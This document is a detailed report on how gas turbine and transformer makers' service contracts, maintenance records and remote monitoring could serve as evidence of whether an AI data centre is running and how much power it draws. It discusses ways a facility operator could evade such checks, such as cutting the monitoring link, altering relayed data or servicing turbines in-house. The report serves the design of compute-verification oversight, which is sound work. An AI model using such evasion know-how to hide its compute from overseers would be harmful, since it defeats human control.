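# Service contracts and remote monitoring of turbines and transformers as evidence of what an AI facility is running

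## What a maker may still know after delivery

A gas turbine burns fuel to drive a generator, and a power transformer changes the voltage of electricity. Power stations and grids have used both for generations, and data centres now buy them too. For years after the sale, the manufacturer often inspects the machine and sells parts for it, and in many cases it also receives readings from the machine's sensors. It may therefore know whether the machine is running and how hard, which sales records don't show.

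Remote monitoring of turbines and transformers could matter for the oversight of artificial intelligence, because large AI models need data centres that draw a great deal of power. If several governments agree to limit the training of new models, or a regulator orders a company to shut a facility during an investigation, somebody has to check that the facility is off, or that it is drawing no more power than the company said it would. They may also need to check whether a campus that everyone believes to be half-built has already started up. Computer chips use electricity when they work, so a facility's power draw puts a rough ceiling on the computing inside it. Any proposal for verifying an AI agreement has to address what a facility is doing, and owning equipment is weak evidence of that.

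### Why turbines wear and transformers mostly don't

The U.S. Department of Energy's *How Gas Turbine Power Plants Work* describes the three main sections of a gas turbine. The compressor draws in air and pressurises it. The combustion system injects fuel into that air and burns the mixture at more than 2,000°F (about 1,100°C). The hot gas then expands through the turbine section, where it spins rows of blades set between rows of fixed ones. The spinning blades turn a shaft that drives the generator.

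Metal parts in the path of that gas wear out, and how quickly depends on how the operator runs the turbine. According to *Factors influencing maintenance intervals for gas turbines*, a guide from the British engineering research organisation TWI, running at peak load wears the blades more than six times as fast as steady running. A trip (a sudden emergency stop) from full load uses up as much of the machine's cyclic life as eight normal starts. Dirty fuel and dusty or salty air also shorten the life of the parts.

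Turbine maintenance depends more on use than on the calendar. CEPA's *Electricity Generation Cost Study* (2025), which the consultancy wrote for the British energy department, sets out the usual schedule. Crews carry out a short inspection after roughly every 8,000 hours of operation. At about 24,000 hours they open the hot sections and repair or replace parts, and at about 48,000 hours they overhaul the whole unit. Frequent starts and stops also count towards the schedule.

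How soon those visits come depends on how the turbine is used. One that runs continuously reaches 8,000 hours in about eleven months. The large grid plant in CEPA's model runs 3,734 hours a year and would take a little over two years. A peaking plant, which runs only when demand is high, might run 500 hours a year and take sixteen years, though its many starts would bring the inspection forward. A data centre that relies on its own turbines for steady power would presumably take close to eleven months, so it would need parts fairly often, from the maker or another supplier.

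Transformers, by contrast, need little routine maintenance. WBDG's *TM 5-686 Power Transformer Maintenance and Acceptance Testing* (1998), a US military manual still in force, calls the transformer one of the most reliable pieces of electrical distribution equipment. It has no moving parts and often keeps working despite neglect and abuse, although neglect hastens its eventual failure. Power Magazine recommends examining and changing the gaskets every three years and maintaining the bushings (the insulated fittings that carry conductors into the tank) as the manufacturer advises. An expert whom the magazine quotes adds that many owners simply run their transformers until they fail.

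A gasket change scheduled every three years happens whether the transformer is busy or idle. Even a complete record of maintenance visits would therefore be weak evidence of how much power the transformer had carried. The maker could go years without hearing anything about it unless the owner has fitted sensors and shares the readings.

### Makers, operators and the contracts between them

The *maker* is the company that designed and built the machine, known in the industry as the original equipment manufacturer, or OEM. The *operator* is the company that runs the machine, whether or not it owns it. These are usually different companies. However, GE Vernova, one of the largest turbine makers, offers in its catalogue, *Gas Power Products and Services*, to take over the daily running of a customer's plant, and advertises more than 1,600 specialists for that work. At such a plant the maker would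 have little need for a sensor feed to learn whether the turbine was on, because its own staff would be running it.

More often the link is a *long-term service agreement*, a multi-year contract under which the maker or another firm maintains the machine, often for a fee tied to its use. A trade editor quoted by the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN said that these contracts usually run for 1 to 22 years and bring makers more revenue than the turbines do.

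Many gas turbines have no long-term service agreement, though. GE Vernova's *Form 10-K*, the annual report it files with US regulators, lists about 7,000 of its gas turbines as installed at the end of 2025. About 1,800 of them, roughly a quarter, were under such agreements, with an average of about ten years remaining. Owners of the rest may buy parts and repairs from the company one job at a time or use an *independent service provider*, a firm that maintains turbines it did not build. The maker probably knows less about those machines, and in some cases it may know nothing.

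*Remote monitoring* means sending sensor readings from a machine to engineers elsewhere, who look for faults. UNIAN reported that Siemens, Alstom and GE had no monitoring centres in Russia when they monitored turbines there, so the data went to the country the equipment came from. *Remote control*, which is easily confused with monitoring, is the ability to change a machine's settings or stop it from a distance. A maker that only monitors can report that a turbine is running, but one with remote control could shut it down, which gives an operator or a government a reason to refuse the connection altogether.

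Some of a maker's digital tools don't show how a turbine is running. GE Vernova sells a system called Live Outage, which records who did which task, and when, while a turbine is down for maintenance. It isn't connected to the plant's operating system or to the screens from which staff run the plant, so it gives the maker a detailed record of the maintenance but no reading of the turbine's output afterwards.

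### Four questions about a machine

Evidence about a facility's power equipment can bear on four separate questions:

- Delivery: did the equipment arrive?
- Running: is it operating now?
- Load: how much power, in megawatts, is it supplying or carrying at a given moment?
- Purpose: what is that power for?

A purchase record shows that somebody ordered a machine, but it is only partial evidence that the machine reached the site. A shipping document or a photograph may be better evidence of delivery.

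Suppose an operator takes delivery of a turbine in January 2026, keeps it in a warehouse for a year, and starts it in January 2027. The purchase record does not change during those two years, but the count of *fired hours*, the hours a turbine has spent burning fuel, stays at zero through 2026 and then begins to climb. Remote monitoring could show the start-up on the first day. If the turbine runs without a break, it reaches its first 8,000-hour inspection around the end of November 2027, so anyone relying on maintenance visits would learn of the start-up about eleven months late, though orders for parts might give an earlier hint.

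Real projects have gaps of this kind. Fermi America, a developer planning a very large AI campus near Amarillo, Texas, agreed in mid-2025 to buy six Siemens SGT-800 turbines, as Proximo's *Fermi America procures gas turbines for Texas AI campus* (2025) reported. The turbines reached Houston in February 2026, more than half a year later, in more than 160 containers aboard seven ships. They still had to travel to the Texas Panhandle in more than 400 truckloads, according to Pipeline & Gas Journal's *Fermi America Receives Siemens Gas Turbines at Port of Houston*. The power plant around them also had to be built, and Fermi has appointed a contractor for that work, according to AJ Bell's *Fermi receives first turbines for Texas AI power project*.

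The Fermi deal has another awkward feature. Proximo names Firebird LNG as a seller, so Fermi did not simply order everything new from the maker. When equipment changes hands like this, the maker's order book may carry the name of a company that has nothing to do with the AI facility. Buyers can also come well before any facility exists. The investment firm Engine No. 1 secured about 4 gigawatts of turbines, along with transformers and breakers, before it had even partnered with the oil company Chevron to develop a power plant, Argus Media reported. That plant is now due to supply Microsoft in 2028. (A gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts, enough for roughly 750,000 American homes.)

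Makers track these stages. For its largest turbine type, the HA, GE Vernova reported 51 units on order at the end of 2025, 43 in installation and commissioning, and 126 in the installed base. The installed units had run for about 3.6 million hours in total, an average of nearly 29,000 hours each. To publish that total, the company must have collected operating hours from its customers in some form, but the total doesn't show how recent or complete its data are for any one turbine.

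An inspector still can't work out a turbine's output from its running hours alone. The grid plant in CEPA's model runs for 43% of the year, but at only about 80% of full power, so its average output is around a third of its maximum. An inspector who saw only the hours would overestimate the electricity it had produced. Maintenance records are harder to interpret because makers often schedule inspections by "equivalent operating hours", which adjust running time for wear. TWI notes that each manufacturer has its own rules for calculating them. A turbine that has tripped several times may be due for inspection after fewer actual running hours than one that has run steadily, so anyone reading the service file would need to know which kind of hour it uses.

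Turbines and transformers provide almost no information about what a facility uses its power for. A megawatt is the same at the generator whether the chips are training a new model, answering users' queries or mining cryptocurrency, and part of it goes to cooling. At a *declared site*, a facility whose existence and purpose its operator has disclosed to whoever checks compliance, load data could at least be compared with what the operator said. An unusually high or low figure would be grounds for asking more, though it wouldn't identify the computation.

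### Grid supply and on-site generation

Which maker could learn anything about a facility depends on where it gets its electricity. Many large AI sites take theirs mainly from the public grid. The research firm SemiAnalysis cites Meta's campuses, which have some generation of their own but still rely mainly on the utilities AEP, in Ohio, and Entergy, in Louisiana. The turbines that supply the grid may be far away, and they also serve every other customer on the network. Their makers might see that a power station is busy, but they could not tell from this whether a particular data centre is running.

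A facility that draws power from the grid has one or more transformers at or near its site to bring the grid's high voltage down to a level it can use. The facility's power passes through them, so a transformer maker with access to the right sensors could in principle estimate the load. The utility's own meter is a more obvious source, and reading it requires no help from the maker.

*On-site generation* means a power plant that serves the facility directly, with or without a grid connection. The industry often calls it "behind-the-meter" power, since the electricity does not pass through the utility's meter. It appeals to developers because it is faster. Cleanview's *Bypassing the Grid* reports that connecting a data centre to the grid can now take as long as seven years. It identified 46 American data centres with plans to build their own power. Together they had 56 gigawatts of capacity,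 about 30% of all the data centre capacity planned in the country. A site with no grid connection has no utility meter to read, which makes the turbine maker a much more useful source of evidence.

Most of this capacity does not exist yet. Bloomberg's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) put the on-site gas power operating at data centres worldwide in March 2026 at 2 gigawatts, with about 114 gigawatts planned. Axios' *A stunning U.S. gas build-out is coming — maybe* (2026) reported a separate count by Global Energy Monitor, a nonprofit that tracks energy projects, of 189 gigawatts planned for on-site use in the United States alone by the middle of the year. Cleanview's founder, Michael Thomas, told Axios that only around 30% of proposed American gas projects have historically reached commercial operation, and that he expects a lower share this time. Two-thirds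 of the gas capacity in development worldwide had no named turbine or engine manufacturer yet, so those projects have no known maker to ask.

Some on-site generation uses fuel cells, which a turbine maker would have nothing to report about. According to SemiAnalysis (2026), Google is installing 930 megawatts of off-grid gas turbines at a campus in Armstrong County, Texas, but it also plans 900 megawatts of fuel cells from Bloom Energy in Wyoming.

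Even if turbines supply all of a site's power, their output may not match the facility's demand from minute to minute. The plant that Engine No. 1 and Chevron are developing for Microsoft will use batteries to absorb swings in the data centre's consumption, Argus Media reported, so the turbines' load would be smoother than the computers'. Its designers also intend to connect it to the grid eventually. The turbines could then cut their output while the data centre ran at full power from the grid, or run at high output to sell electricity while the data centre stood idle.

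## What a long-term service agreement obliges each side to do

Equipment makers and power companies usually keep their service contracts private, but a few have become public. In June 1999 the American power company Tenaska hired General Electric (GE), from which GE Vernova was later spun off, to maintain six large gas turbines that Tenaska planned to install in Heard County, Georgia. Tenaska's *Long Term Parts & Long Term Service Contract* (1999) is on file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, with most of its prices removed. The Heard County plant has run since 2001 and can generate 945 megawatts with a staff of 12, according to Tenaska (2026).

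The contract is old, but GE Vernova still signs agreements of much the same design. Latvenergo's *Maintenance and Services Agreement for TPP-2 Gas Turbines* (2025) covers two turbines at a power station in Riga for ten years from December 2025. The Latvian utility published the general terms but withheld the appendices on monitoring, counting hours and termination. The Georgia contract shows how GE has handled those matters before. For comparison, JEA's *Long-Term Service Agreement Specification Term Sheet* sets out what the public utility of Jacksonville, Florida, wanted when it invited bids to service a new gas plant. A maker may not have agreed to all of it.

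### Duration and price

The Georgia contract required GE to maintain each turbine until its first major inspection or for thirty years, whichever came first, and allowed Tenaska to extend the term to the second major inspection. GE recommended a major inspection after about 2,400 "factored starts", meaning starts weighted for the strain they put on the machine. A turbine that averaged 80 factored starts a year would reach that inspection in thirty years, and one that averaged 200 would reach it in twelve.

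Counting by starts suits a plant that switches on for the busy hours of the day. A turbine that powers a data centre might start only a few times a year, so its contract would need to count hours as well. JEA asked for a term lasting roughly until the second major inspection, and asked the maker to state how many hours or starts that would take. If major inspections come every 48,000 hours, as in CEPA's schedule, a turbine running 8,000 hours a year would reach the second one in twelve years.

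Tenaska owed GE a fixed monthly fee for each turbine from the month it passed its acceptance tests. GE also charged monthly for factored starts, but the first 24 per turbine each year were free. At the end of the year, GE charged extra if the average exceeded 16 weighted hours per start.

This makes the monthly bills poor evidence of how much a turbine has run. A turbine that starts on 2 January and runs without a stop until December uses only one of its 24 free starts, so its monthly charges are the same as those for a turbine that stood idle all year. Only the hours charge at the end of the year would differ.

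Fees in the Riga contract are tied more closely to use. Latvenergo expects to pay up to €50.6 million, or about €2.5 million per turbine per year, at rates that depend on how many hours each turbine operates. JEA asked for quarterly invoices based on actual operation in the previous quarter. But GE Vernova advertises "flexible billing" for its long-term agreements, so an inspector can't assume that every fee depends on running hours.

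A service contract may also contain a forecast of how much the turbines will run. The Riga price is based on past load data and projected future load, and JEA told bidders to expect up to 6,000 hours and between 100 and 200 starts a year. An AI company would probably have to give a manufacturer similar figures before getting a price. If the company had told a regulator that the same turbines were for emergencies only, a forecast of 8,000 hours a year would contradict that claim before the plant started running.

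### How GE weights hours and starts

The Riga contract's name for wear-adjusted hours is "factored fired hours". GE explains adjustments of this kind in its maintenance guide for heavy-duty turbines, GER-3620. GE Vernova's *Best practices* page recommends the guide to owners who are planning maintenance. The central quantity is the maintenance factor:

maintenance factor = factored hours ÷ actual hours

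Dividing the standard interval between inspections by this factor gives the recommended interval for a particular machine. A factor of 2 halves it.

Combined Cycle Journal's *Are your GE B/E-Class hot parts and rotor* names edition P as the latest version of the guide. The formula it quotes, for the life of the rotor (the turbine's rotating shaft and discs), comes from edition K of 2004:

rotor maintenance factor = (H + 2P + 2T) ÷ (H + P)

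Here H is the number of hours at normal loads and P the number at peak load, when the operator fires the turbine hotter than its normal rating to get extra power. T is the time on turning gear, a motor that rotates the shaft slowly after a shutdown so it cools evenly. GE's standard interval for inspecting the rotor is 200,000 factored hours or 5,000 factored starts. For parts in the hot gas path, the guide gives peak hours a weight of six.

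Suppose a turbine runs for 7,500 hours at normal load and 500 at peak in one year, and spends another 100 hours on turning gear. Its rotor has accumulated 7,500 + 1,000 + 200 = 8,700 factored hours. Its hot parts have accumulated 7,500 + 3,000 = 10,500, if no other adjustments apply. Dividing 10,500 by the 8,000 hours the turbine burned fuel gives a maintenance factor of about 1.31, which would bring a 24,000-hour inspection forward to about 18,300 hours of actual running. Mistaking either factored total for clock time would overestimate the turbine's use. The rotor total also rises during hours on turning gear, when the turbine burns no fuel.

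GE's guide makes no matching reduction for low load, so each of those hours counts in full. The consultant Luke Williams disputes this rule in *Updating calculations of maintenance intervals, factored hours*. He recorded how long one GE turbine ran below its normal exhaust temperature over 19 months, and concluded that its maintenance intervals could safely be about 9% longer. His calculation covers a single machine and doesn't directly measure wear. Even if makers adopted the correction, it would give an inspector only a weak indication of load.

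Starts have a weighting of their own. The Georgia contract used this formula:

factored starts = 0.5 × A + B + trip adjustment

A is the number of start-and-stop cycles in which the turbine stayed below 60% load, and B is the number of normal ones. The adjustment for a trip depended on the load at that moment, so GE needed a load figure for every trip. An attempted start that never connected the turbine to the grid did not count. These details would interest an inspector, who could not recover them from the total alone, because ten factored starts might be ten normal cycles or twenty that stayed below 60% load.

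Some methods combine hours and starts in a single number. PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, did this in its rules for power plant maintenance costs (PJM, 2012). It counted one start of an industrial turbine as ten hours at normal full load, and one start of an aircraft-type turbine as five. With the industrial weighting, a total of 8,000 hours could mean 8,000 hours of unbroken running, or 4,000 hours of running and 400 starts. JEA wanted the maker to provide its formulas for equivalent hours and starts, and an inspector should ask for them too.

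### What an invoice for 8,000 hours proves

A turbine rated at 50 megawatts, whose maker bills for 8,000 actual fired hours in a year, would have produced 50 × 8,000 = 400,000 megawatt-hours, or 400 gigawatt-hours (GWh), at full load. At 40% load, it would have supplied 20 megawatts and produced 160 GWh. The maker would charge the same amount for those hours in either case.

The invoice is therefore good evidence that the turbine ran for most of the year, and it puts an upper limit of around 400 GWh on the energy it generated. If the turbine ran at full load whenever it was on, its output averaged about 46 megawatts over all 8,760 hours of the year. At 40% load, the average was about 18 megawatts. The invoice would show a violation if a government had ordered the turbine to stay off, but it wouldn't show whether the operator had kept an agreement to hold the site's average below 30 megawatts.

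Factored hours widen the range further, because each hour at peak load counts as six for hot parts. In principle, 8,000 factored hours could mean only 1,333 hours of running at peak load, which at 50 megawatts is about 67 GWh. The Georgia contract assumed no peak-load running, which removes the largest distortion. The equivalent assumptions for Riga are in a confidential appendix.

Adding up the invoices for a whole site doesn't reveal how much electricity it used. Suppose a data centre needs a steady 200 megawatts and has six 50-megawatt turbines. It could run four at full load, or all six at two-thirds load so that the others can take over at once if one fails. Over 8,000 hours it would use 1,600 GWh either way, but the maker would bill for 32,000 turbine-hours in the first case and 48,000 in the second.

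The number of starts helps to show the pattern of use, though neither starts nor running hours give the load. A turbine with 8,000 hours and three starts served something that needed power day and night, which could be a data centre, a factory or the grid. One with 4,000 hours and 300 starts was probably following daily demand.

Parts orders and inspection bookings show that a turbine is approaching a certain amount of wear. GE and Tenaska were to plan each major piece of work about six months ahead, and JEA wanted parts on site at least 30 days before an inspection. The dates are only approximate evidence of use, though. JEA also wanted the right to move an inspection by 10% of its scheduled hours or starts without the maker's approval. For a 24,000-hour inspection, that is 2,400 hours either way, or 100 days of continuous running.

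The worn parts may be better evidence of a turbine's operating hours than the paperwork. In Georgia, GE had the right to take the parts it replaced, and the Florida terms also return them to the maker. Blades that have spent three years in hot gas look different from blades kept in storage, so the maker's engineers might notice if an operator had understated its hours.

### Operating records and the data connection

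Makers receive much more data than their invoices show. Tenaska had to keep a "rigorous and explicit operating log" and fuel records, and give GE's staff access to the plant's operating data. The fuel records would narrow the energy estimate considerably, because an engineer can use the amount of gas a turbine burned and its efficiency to calculate roughly how much electricity it produced, which isn't possible from operating hours alone.

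The contract also required GE to send a technical adviser to the site at least once a month, who would almost certainly notice whether a turbine was running. JEA asked for a services director on site at least three or four days a week. Visits that frequent would make it hard to hide an unauthorised start for long, even if no sensor data left the plant.

GE and Tenaska each had a financial reason to keep the records accurate. GE guaranteed that the plant would be available 97% of the time. Tenaska owed GE $200,000 for each percentage point above that, and GE owed Tenaska an equal credit for each point below, up to an initial limit of $600,000 a year. The two companies therefore had to certify a joint record of every outage and every loss of capacity caused by a fault, with its time, length and cause. The guarantee's definitions include the megawatt-hours that the plant's customer requested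 and received, so GE probably saw yearly energy totals, although the page with the formula is missing from the public copy.

A turbine that is ready to run but switched off still counts as available in the ordinary sense of the word, so an availability score near 100% does not prove that it generated any power.

GE installed its own computer at the plant to collect live data from the turbine's control system and send them by telephone to a monitoring centre in Schenectady, New York. Tenaska had to provide a direct, dedicated phone line and keep it connected at all times. Its staff could not alter the computer or its link to the data. The equipment was passive, so GE could use it to monitor the turbine but not to control it.

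These terms would make it difficult for an operator to feed the maker false data without breaking the contract, but cutting the phone line would be easier. GE could end the agreement for a serious breach only after giving written notice and allowing 30 days for a remedy, and the two companies might have argued over whether a dead phone line was serious enough. GE also refused liability for failing to watch the data or report a problem. An inspector who relied on this connection would need someone to be obliged to report gaps in it, and this contract obliged no one to do so.

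The public part of Latvenergo's Riga contract defines the monitoring system as equipment that GE Vernova "may" use "from time to time". This wording does not oblige GE Vernova to stay connected, though the full contract may have stronger or weaker terms. JEA asked for remote monitoring, with the manufacturer paying to set up the link and sending a monthly summary.

### Who may see the data

Under the Florida terms, JEA would own the data from the monitoring system. JEA could presumably give the data to an inspector without asking the maker, but the inspector would then be relying on the operator's copy.

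GE Vernova may collect and use performance data from the turbines and plant in Riga as it sees fit, provided it doesn't name the owner in connection with any specific data to anyone outside its group of companies. It can therefore publish the combined running hours of a turbine type, but it can't volunteer the kind of statement an inspector would need, such as that Latvenergo's first turbine ran last Tuesday.

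A separate article covers information that either company has labelled confidential. The recipient may use it only to carry out the contract and may share it only with a limited group, such as staff who need it, lawyers and auditors. The recipient may also disclose it when the law requires, but must first promptly notify the other company and cooperate reasonably in trying to keep the information confidential.

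A regulator with the legal power to demand records could probably get them from the turbine's maker, but the operator would hear of the demand first and could challenge it or shut the turbine down before the data arrived. Advance notice may not matter much for routine checks at a declared site, since the records of past operation would already exist. It would matter more in an investigation of an operator that was hiding something.

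The 1999 contract has no exception for disclosure required by law. A court order would normally override a private promise of secrecy, but a maker with such a contract would have reason to resist any request not backed by an order. The contract does allow disclosure if the company that supplied the information approves it in writing, so an AI company that wants to prove its compliance can simply give the maker permission in advance.

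Neither GE contract restricts how the electricity is used. But Latvenergo promised not to use the parts and services at a nuclear installation, or in making chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and Tenaska accepted a similar ban on nuclear use. So makers already put conditions on how customers use their products. A promise about computing would be harder for them to check, because a turbine engineer has no reason to enter the data hall.

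### Ending the contract or moving it to another firm

Once the Georgia project was under way, GE and Tenaska could end their contract only for specific reasons. Either could end it if the other became insolvent or failed to correct a serious breach. Tenaska could also end it if the customer for its electricity cancelled, and GE could suspend its work after 30 days' notice if Tenaska didn't pay. When the monitoring arrangement ended, GE would remove its computer from the site.

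JEA asked for the right to end the agreement without a termination payment after the first major inspection, if it gave notice within 90 days. A turbine running 8,000 hours a year would reach a 48,000-hour inspection in six years, so under a similar clause the maker of a data centre's turbines might lose access to them quite early in their lives. The Riga agreement's termination terms are confidential, but its public part makes all work subject to export controls and commits both companies to comply with sanctions. Sanctions led makers to break off contracts in Russia.

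The maker can stay involved after a turbine changes owner, and may know about the change before anyone else outside the deal. GE had to sign a consent when Tenaska transferred the Georgia contract to a partnership, Tenaska Georgia Partners. That partnership still owns the plant, but the original agreement is in its parent company's name. In Riga, even the sale of a controlling interest in the owner counts as a transfer that needs GE Vernova's written consent. A current service file could therefore show who controls a turbine more reliably than the original purchase record.

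An independent service provider, rather than the maker, may hold that file. Such providers compete for this work, and large owners can move many plants to a new provider at once. The *Master Maintenance Services Agreement* in Law Insider's online contract library covers several plants of the American power company Calpine. One way for the owner to bring a plant under it was to end the plant's existing agreement with GE, Siemens or another firm. The original maker might still sell parts to such a plant, but it would no longer have a service contract entitling it to a record of the running hours.

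Turbine makers also service each other's machines. GE offers to service certain Siemens and Mitsubishi gas turbines, including the SGT-800, the model that Fermi America bought for its campus in Texas. An inspector asking Siemens about an SGT-800 might therefore find that a competitor has the records.

Operators' own staff already do some of the maintenance. In both Georgia and Riga, the owner handles routine work such as changing filters, lubricating parts and replacing sensors. An operator with enough skilled people could do much more. JEA reserved the right to take over all remaining maintenance if the maker defaulted, or to pay another firm to do it, and to buy the maker's parts at half price. If an AI company serviced its own turbines, there might be no outside firm with a full record of their use.

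Many gas turbines are not under long-term agreements with their makers, which limits what any maker knows about how they are run. According to an undated GE Vernova summary, more than 2,000 of 7,000 gas turbines are under such agreements, slightly above the quarter given in its annual report. The share could well be higher at AI facilities, because their turbines are mostly new and many of the buyers have never run a power station.

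## GE's monitoring centre in Atlanta

The Georgia contract required Tenaska to keep a phone line open to GE's monitoring centre in Schenectady. GE later moved the centre to Atlanta, where GE Vernova now runs it. Two GE engineers, Justin Eggart and Rahul Chadha, described its work to POWER magazine in the early 2020s. GE set it up in the mid-1990s with five people investigating problems on a handful of gas turbines. By the time of the interview it had a team of 100, with technicians working in three shifts to cover 24 hours a day.

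A connection to a centre like this gives a maker much better evidence than a service file, because the maker receives the generator's output in megawatts while the turbine is running and doesn't have to estimate it from operating hours or worn parts.

### From the sensor to the engineer

A gas turbine needs sensors even if nobody monitors it remotely, because its control system uses them to regulate fuel and to stop the machine when something goes wrong. GE (2015) counted more than 100 physical sensors on one of its units, plus 300 "virtual" ones, whose values software calculates from other readings.

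The control system passes the readings to a second computer at the plant, which GE calls the on-site monitor. In *GE On Site Monitor (OSM)*, a thread on the engineers' forum Control.com, one user described it as an ordinary PC with a network card and some GE software. The user added that GE usually supplies one with a service contract or where it has large warranty obligations. Nothing in that description suggests the hardware is built to resist tampering.

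The GE patent *Remote diagnostic system and method collecting sensor data* (Almstead, Morjaria and Longtin, 2002) describes how the on-site computer can select which readings to save. The computer saves many readings at the same moment, at regular intervals, so that engineers can compare them. It also saves any reading that changes by more than a set amount, which is 1 megawatt for the generator's output. If the output stays steady, the computer still saves it after a maximum interval of 1,800, presumably seconds, or half an hour. GE's present settings may differ.

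That maximum interval should help an inspector distinguish a turbine that is switched off from a broken connection. A turbine that is off but still connected produces a record of zero megawatts every half-hour, while a broken connection produces no record.

In the patented design, the on-site monitor sent a pager message when it detected a problem, and the centre then phoned the plant's computer to fetch the data. GE now collects data continuously. Kellner (2018) reported in *Mission Critical* that a million sensors were sending 200 billion data points a day, some to GE's cloud servers and some to computers on the machines themselves.

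Operators worry that an attacker could get in through the connection used to send data out. Waterfall Security's *Waterfall for GE OSM* (2023) advertises a device to prevent this. It copies the on-site monitor's data to a server outside the plant's control network, through hardware that can transmit in only one direction, and GE's engineers work from the copy. GE Power's *Monitoring & Diagnostics Service* (2020), a fact sheet for owners of industrial steam turbines, describes a gateway that can read data from the control system but can't change anything. It requires a reliable internet connection but no extra sensors.

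Other connections let GE act on the machine. GE Vernova's *Data-driven decisions*, for example, describes the company's offer to tune a turbine's combustion remotely. Since an inspector only needs the readings, an operator could send them through one-way hardware that gives GE no control over the turbine. But this setup adds a server, which gives a dishonest operator one more place to alter the data.

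In Atlanta, software runs more than 300 analyses on the incoming readings. Many of them compare the turbine with a *digital twin*, a computer model that predicts what a healthy machine would show at the same settings. If the difference is large enough, the software adds an alert to a queue. The next free technician checks whether a bad sensor caused the alert and passes difficult cases to specialists, who work in 13 countries as well as Atlanta. Eggart estimated that customers didn't know about more than half of the problems the centre finds. Kellner describes a case in which GE warned a plant about a turbine bearing when the plant's staff had noticed nothing. They checked the bearing at the next maintenance session and found that it wasn't getting enough oil and was going to fail.

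All of this is designed to find faults, so a healthy turbine starting up at a site that a government had ordered to stay off would probably trigger no alert. The technicians aren't assigned to particular plants, so they wouldn't necessarily know that the start was unusual. An inspector would have to ask GE to add a rule for that site, such as reporting any output above zero, which should be easy compared with what the software already does. GE had about 600 terabytes of stored data at the time of the interview, so it could probably also say what a turbine was doing last month.

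### What each signal shows

The patent lists well over a hundred signals for a turbine at a power station. A live reading of any kind is good evidence of delivery, because it means that somebody has installed the turbine and wired it up. The signals differ in what they show about running and load:

| Signal | Is the turbine running? | At what load? |
|---|---|---|
| Generator output, in megawatts | Yes, if above zero | Yes, directly |
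| Shaft speed | Yes; a turbine on turning gear rotates far more slowly | Poor evidence, since most generators turn at a fixed speed at any load |
| Fuel flow | Yes | Good estimate, if the turbine's efficiency is known |
| Exhaust temperature | Yes | Rough estimate |
| Vibration | Yes | Poor evidence |
| Count of fired hours | Yes, over a period | No |
| Counts of starts and trips | Shows that it started or stopped | No |

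The patent's list also includes barometric pressure, humidity and the temperature of the air entering the turbine. An inspector could in principle compare these with local weather records to check whether the turbine was where the operator said it was. The comparison would be most useful for turbines on trailers, which an operator can move with little construction work.

GE uses the load figure constantly. Every five minutes, its software runs a thermodynamic model of each gas turbine to check, among other things, its heat rate:

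heat rate = energy in the fuel ÷ electricity produced

A rising heat rate means the turbine is wasting more fuel, often because dirt has built up in the compressor. GE needs both the fuel flow and the output to calculate the heat rate, so it should get a load figure for each connected turbine 288 times a day.

An invoice for 8,000 fired hours from a 50-megawatt turbine doesn't show whether the turbine generated 160 GWh or 400 GWh. Adding up the five-minute readings would give the total, and the individual readings would show whether the turbine exceeded 30 megawatts on a particular afternoon.

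GE collects far more detail when a turbine shuts down unexpectedly. GE wrote in January 2017, about a new centre in Kuala Lumpur, that its system takes readings every millisecond for two minutes before and after an incident. The Atlanta staff aim to call the customer within 20 minutes, after five minutes of gathering data and 15 of analysis. The recording would show the load just before the shutdown, and might show whether the turbine failed first or demand for its power disappeared first. If demand disappeared first, a data centre could have suddenly disconnected, but a fault elsewhere on the network could look much the same.

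Customers with GE's aeroderivative turbines, which are adapted from aircraft engines, can see some of GE's data through a web portal. The portal displays the data the on-site monitor has sent, and GE plans to add output in megawatts. An operator who wanted to prove compliance could give an inspector a login. The inspector would see GE's copy of the data, which the operator would find harder to edit than its own files.

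### How many machines the centre monitors

Eggart told POWER that the centre monitored about 1,000 power plants, with 2,500 gas turbines and more than 500 steam turbines. Chadha said it covered 86 countries. The latest figures, more than 900 plants and 3,000 turbines, come from GE Vernova's December 2025 job advertisement, *Monitoring and Diagnostics Engineer*. The fleet may hardly have changed, since Eggart's turbine figures also add up to about 3,000.

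GE also published earlier totals, starting with a press release from GE Intelligent Platforms (2009). GE didn't always count the same things, so the rows below are not strictly comparable.

| Date | Machines | Sites | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2009 | More than 1,100 units | Not given | GE Intelligent Platforms |
| 2014 | More than 1,500 gas turbines and generators | 502 sites in 58 countries | GE |
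| August 2018 | 5,000 turbines, generators and other machines | More than 950 plants in 75 countries | Kellner |
| 2020 | More than 2,500 "assets" | Not given | GE Power |
| Early 2020s | 2,500 gas turbines and over 500 steam turbines | About 1,000 plants in 86 countries | POWER |
| December 2025 | 3,000 turbines | More than 900 plants | GE Vernova |

Most of these machines are probably at ordinary power stations. In POWER's 2018 article *An Inside Look at Digital Transformation*, Eggart wrote that the centre oversaw more than 1,500 turbines with a combined capacity of over 200 gigawatts. The turbines averaged roughly 130 megawatts each, more than twice the size of those Fermi America bought.

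Even GE's publicity reveals something about how much the machines run. In 2014 the centre collected more than 30,000 operating hours of data a day from its 1,500 or so machines:

30,000 ÷ 1,500 = 20 hours per machine per day

GE Power's figures for 2020 were 50,000 hours a day from 2,500 machines, which is again 20 hours each, so the average connected machine was running for about five-sixths of the day. The average doesn't show how running time varied between machines. A group with 1,250 machines running all day and 250 idle would also average 20 hours. But GE must hold the hours for individual machines, which an inspector would want.

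These totals are rough. GE's database held more than 100 million operating hours in March 2015 and more than 220 million in 2020, and even 50,000 hours a day wouldn't account for the increase. GE may have added older records, or the 2015 total may have been well above 100 million. An inspector should ask for a machine's own log rather than try to infer how it ran from GE's published fleet figures.

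### Why the readings have to agree

Sensor failures are among the most common problems the Atlanta engineers find, according to Eggart. They can often tell that a sensor has failed because a turbine's readings constrain one another. Almost all the energy in the fuel leaves the machine either as electricity or as heat in the exhaust, so to a good approximation:

fuel flow × energy per kilogram of fuel = electrical output + exhaust heat

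exhaust heat = exhaust flow × heat capacity × (exhaust temperature − inlet temperature)

Suppose a 50-megawatt turbine burns 2.6 kilograms of natural gas a second. Each kilogram contains about 50 megajoules, so the fuel supplies 130 megawatts of heat. If the generator is producing 50 megawatts, the other 80 must be in the exhaust. With 135 kilograms of exhaust gas a second and a heat capacity of 1.1 kilojoules per kilogram per degree, the exhaust must be about 540°C hotter than the incoming air, or roughly 555°C on a 15°C day.

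Suppose the output meter breaks and shows 20 megawatts. If that were true, the exhaust would be carrying away 110 megawatts and its temperature would be about 755°C. The exhaust thermometers still read 555°C and the fuel flow hasn't changed, so the meter is probably wrong. Other readings, such as the position of the fuel valve and the pressure after the compressor, can confirm this.

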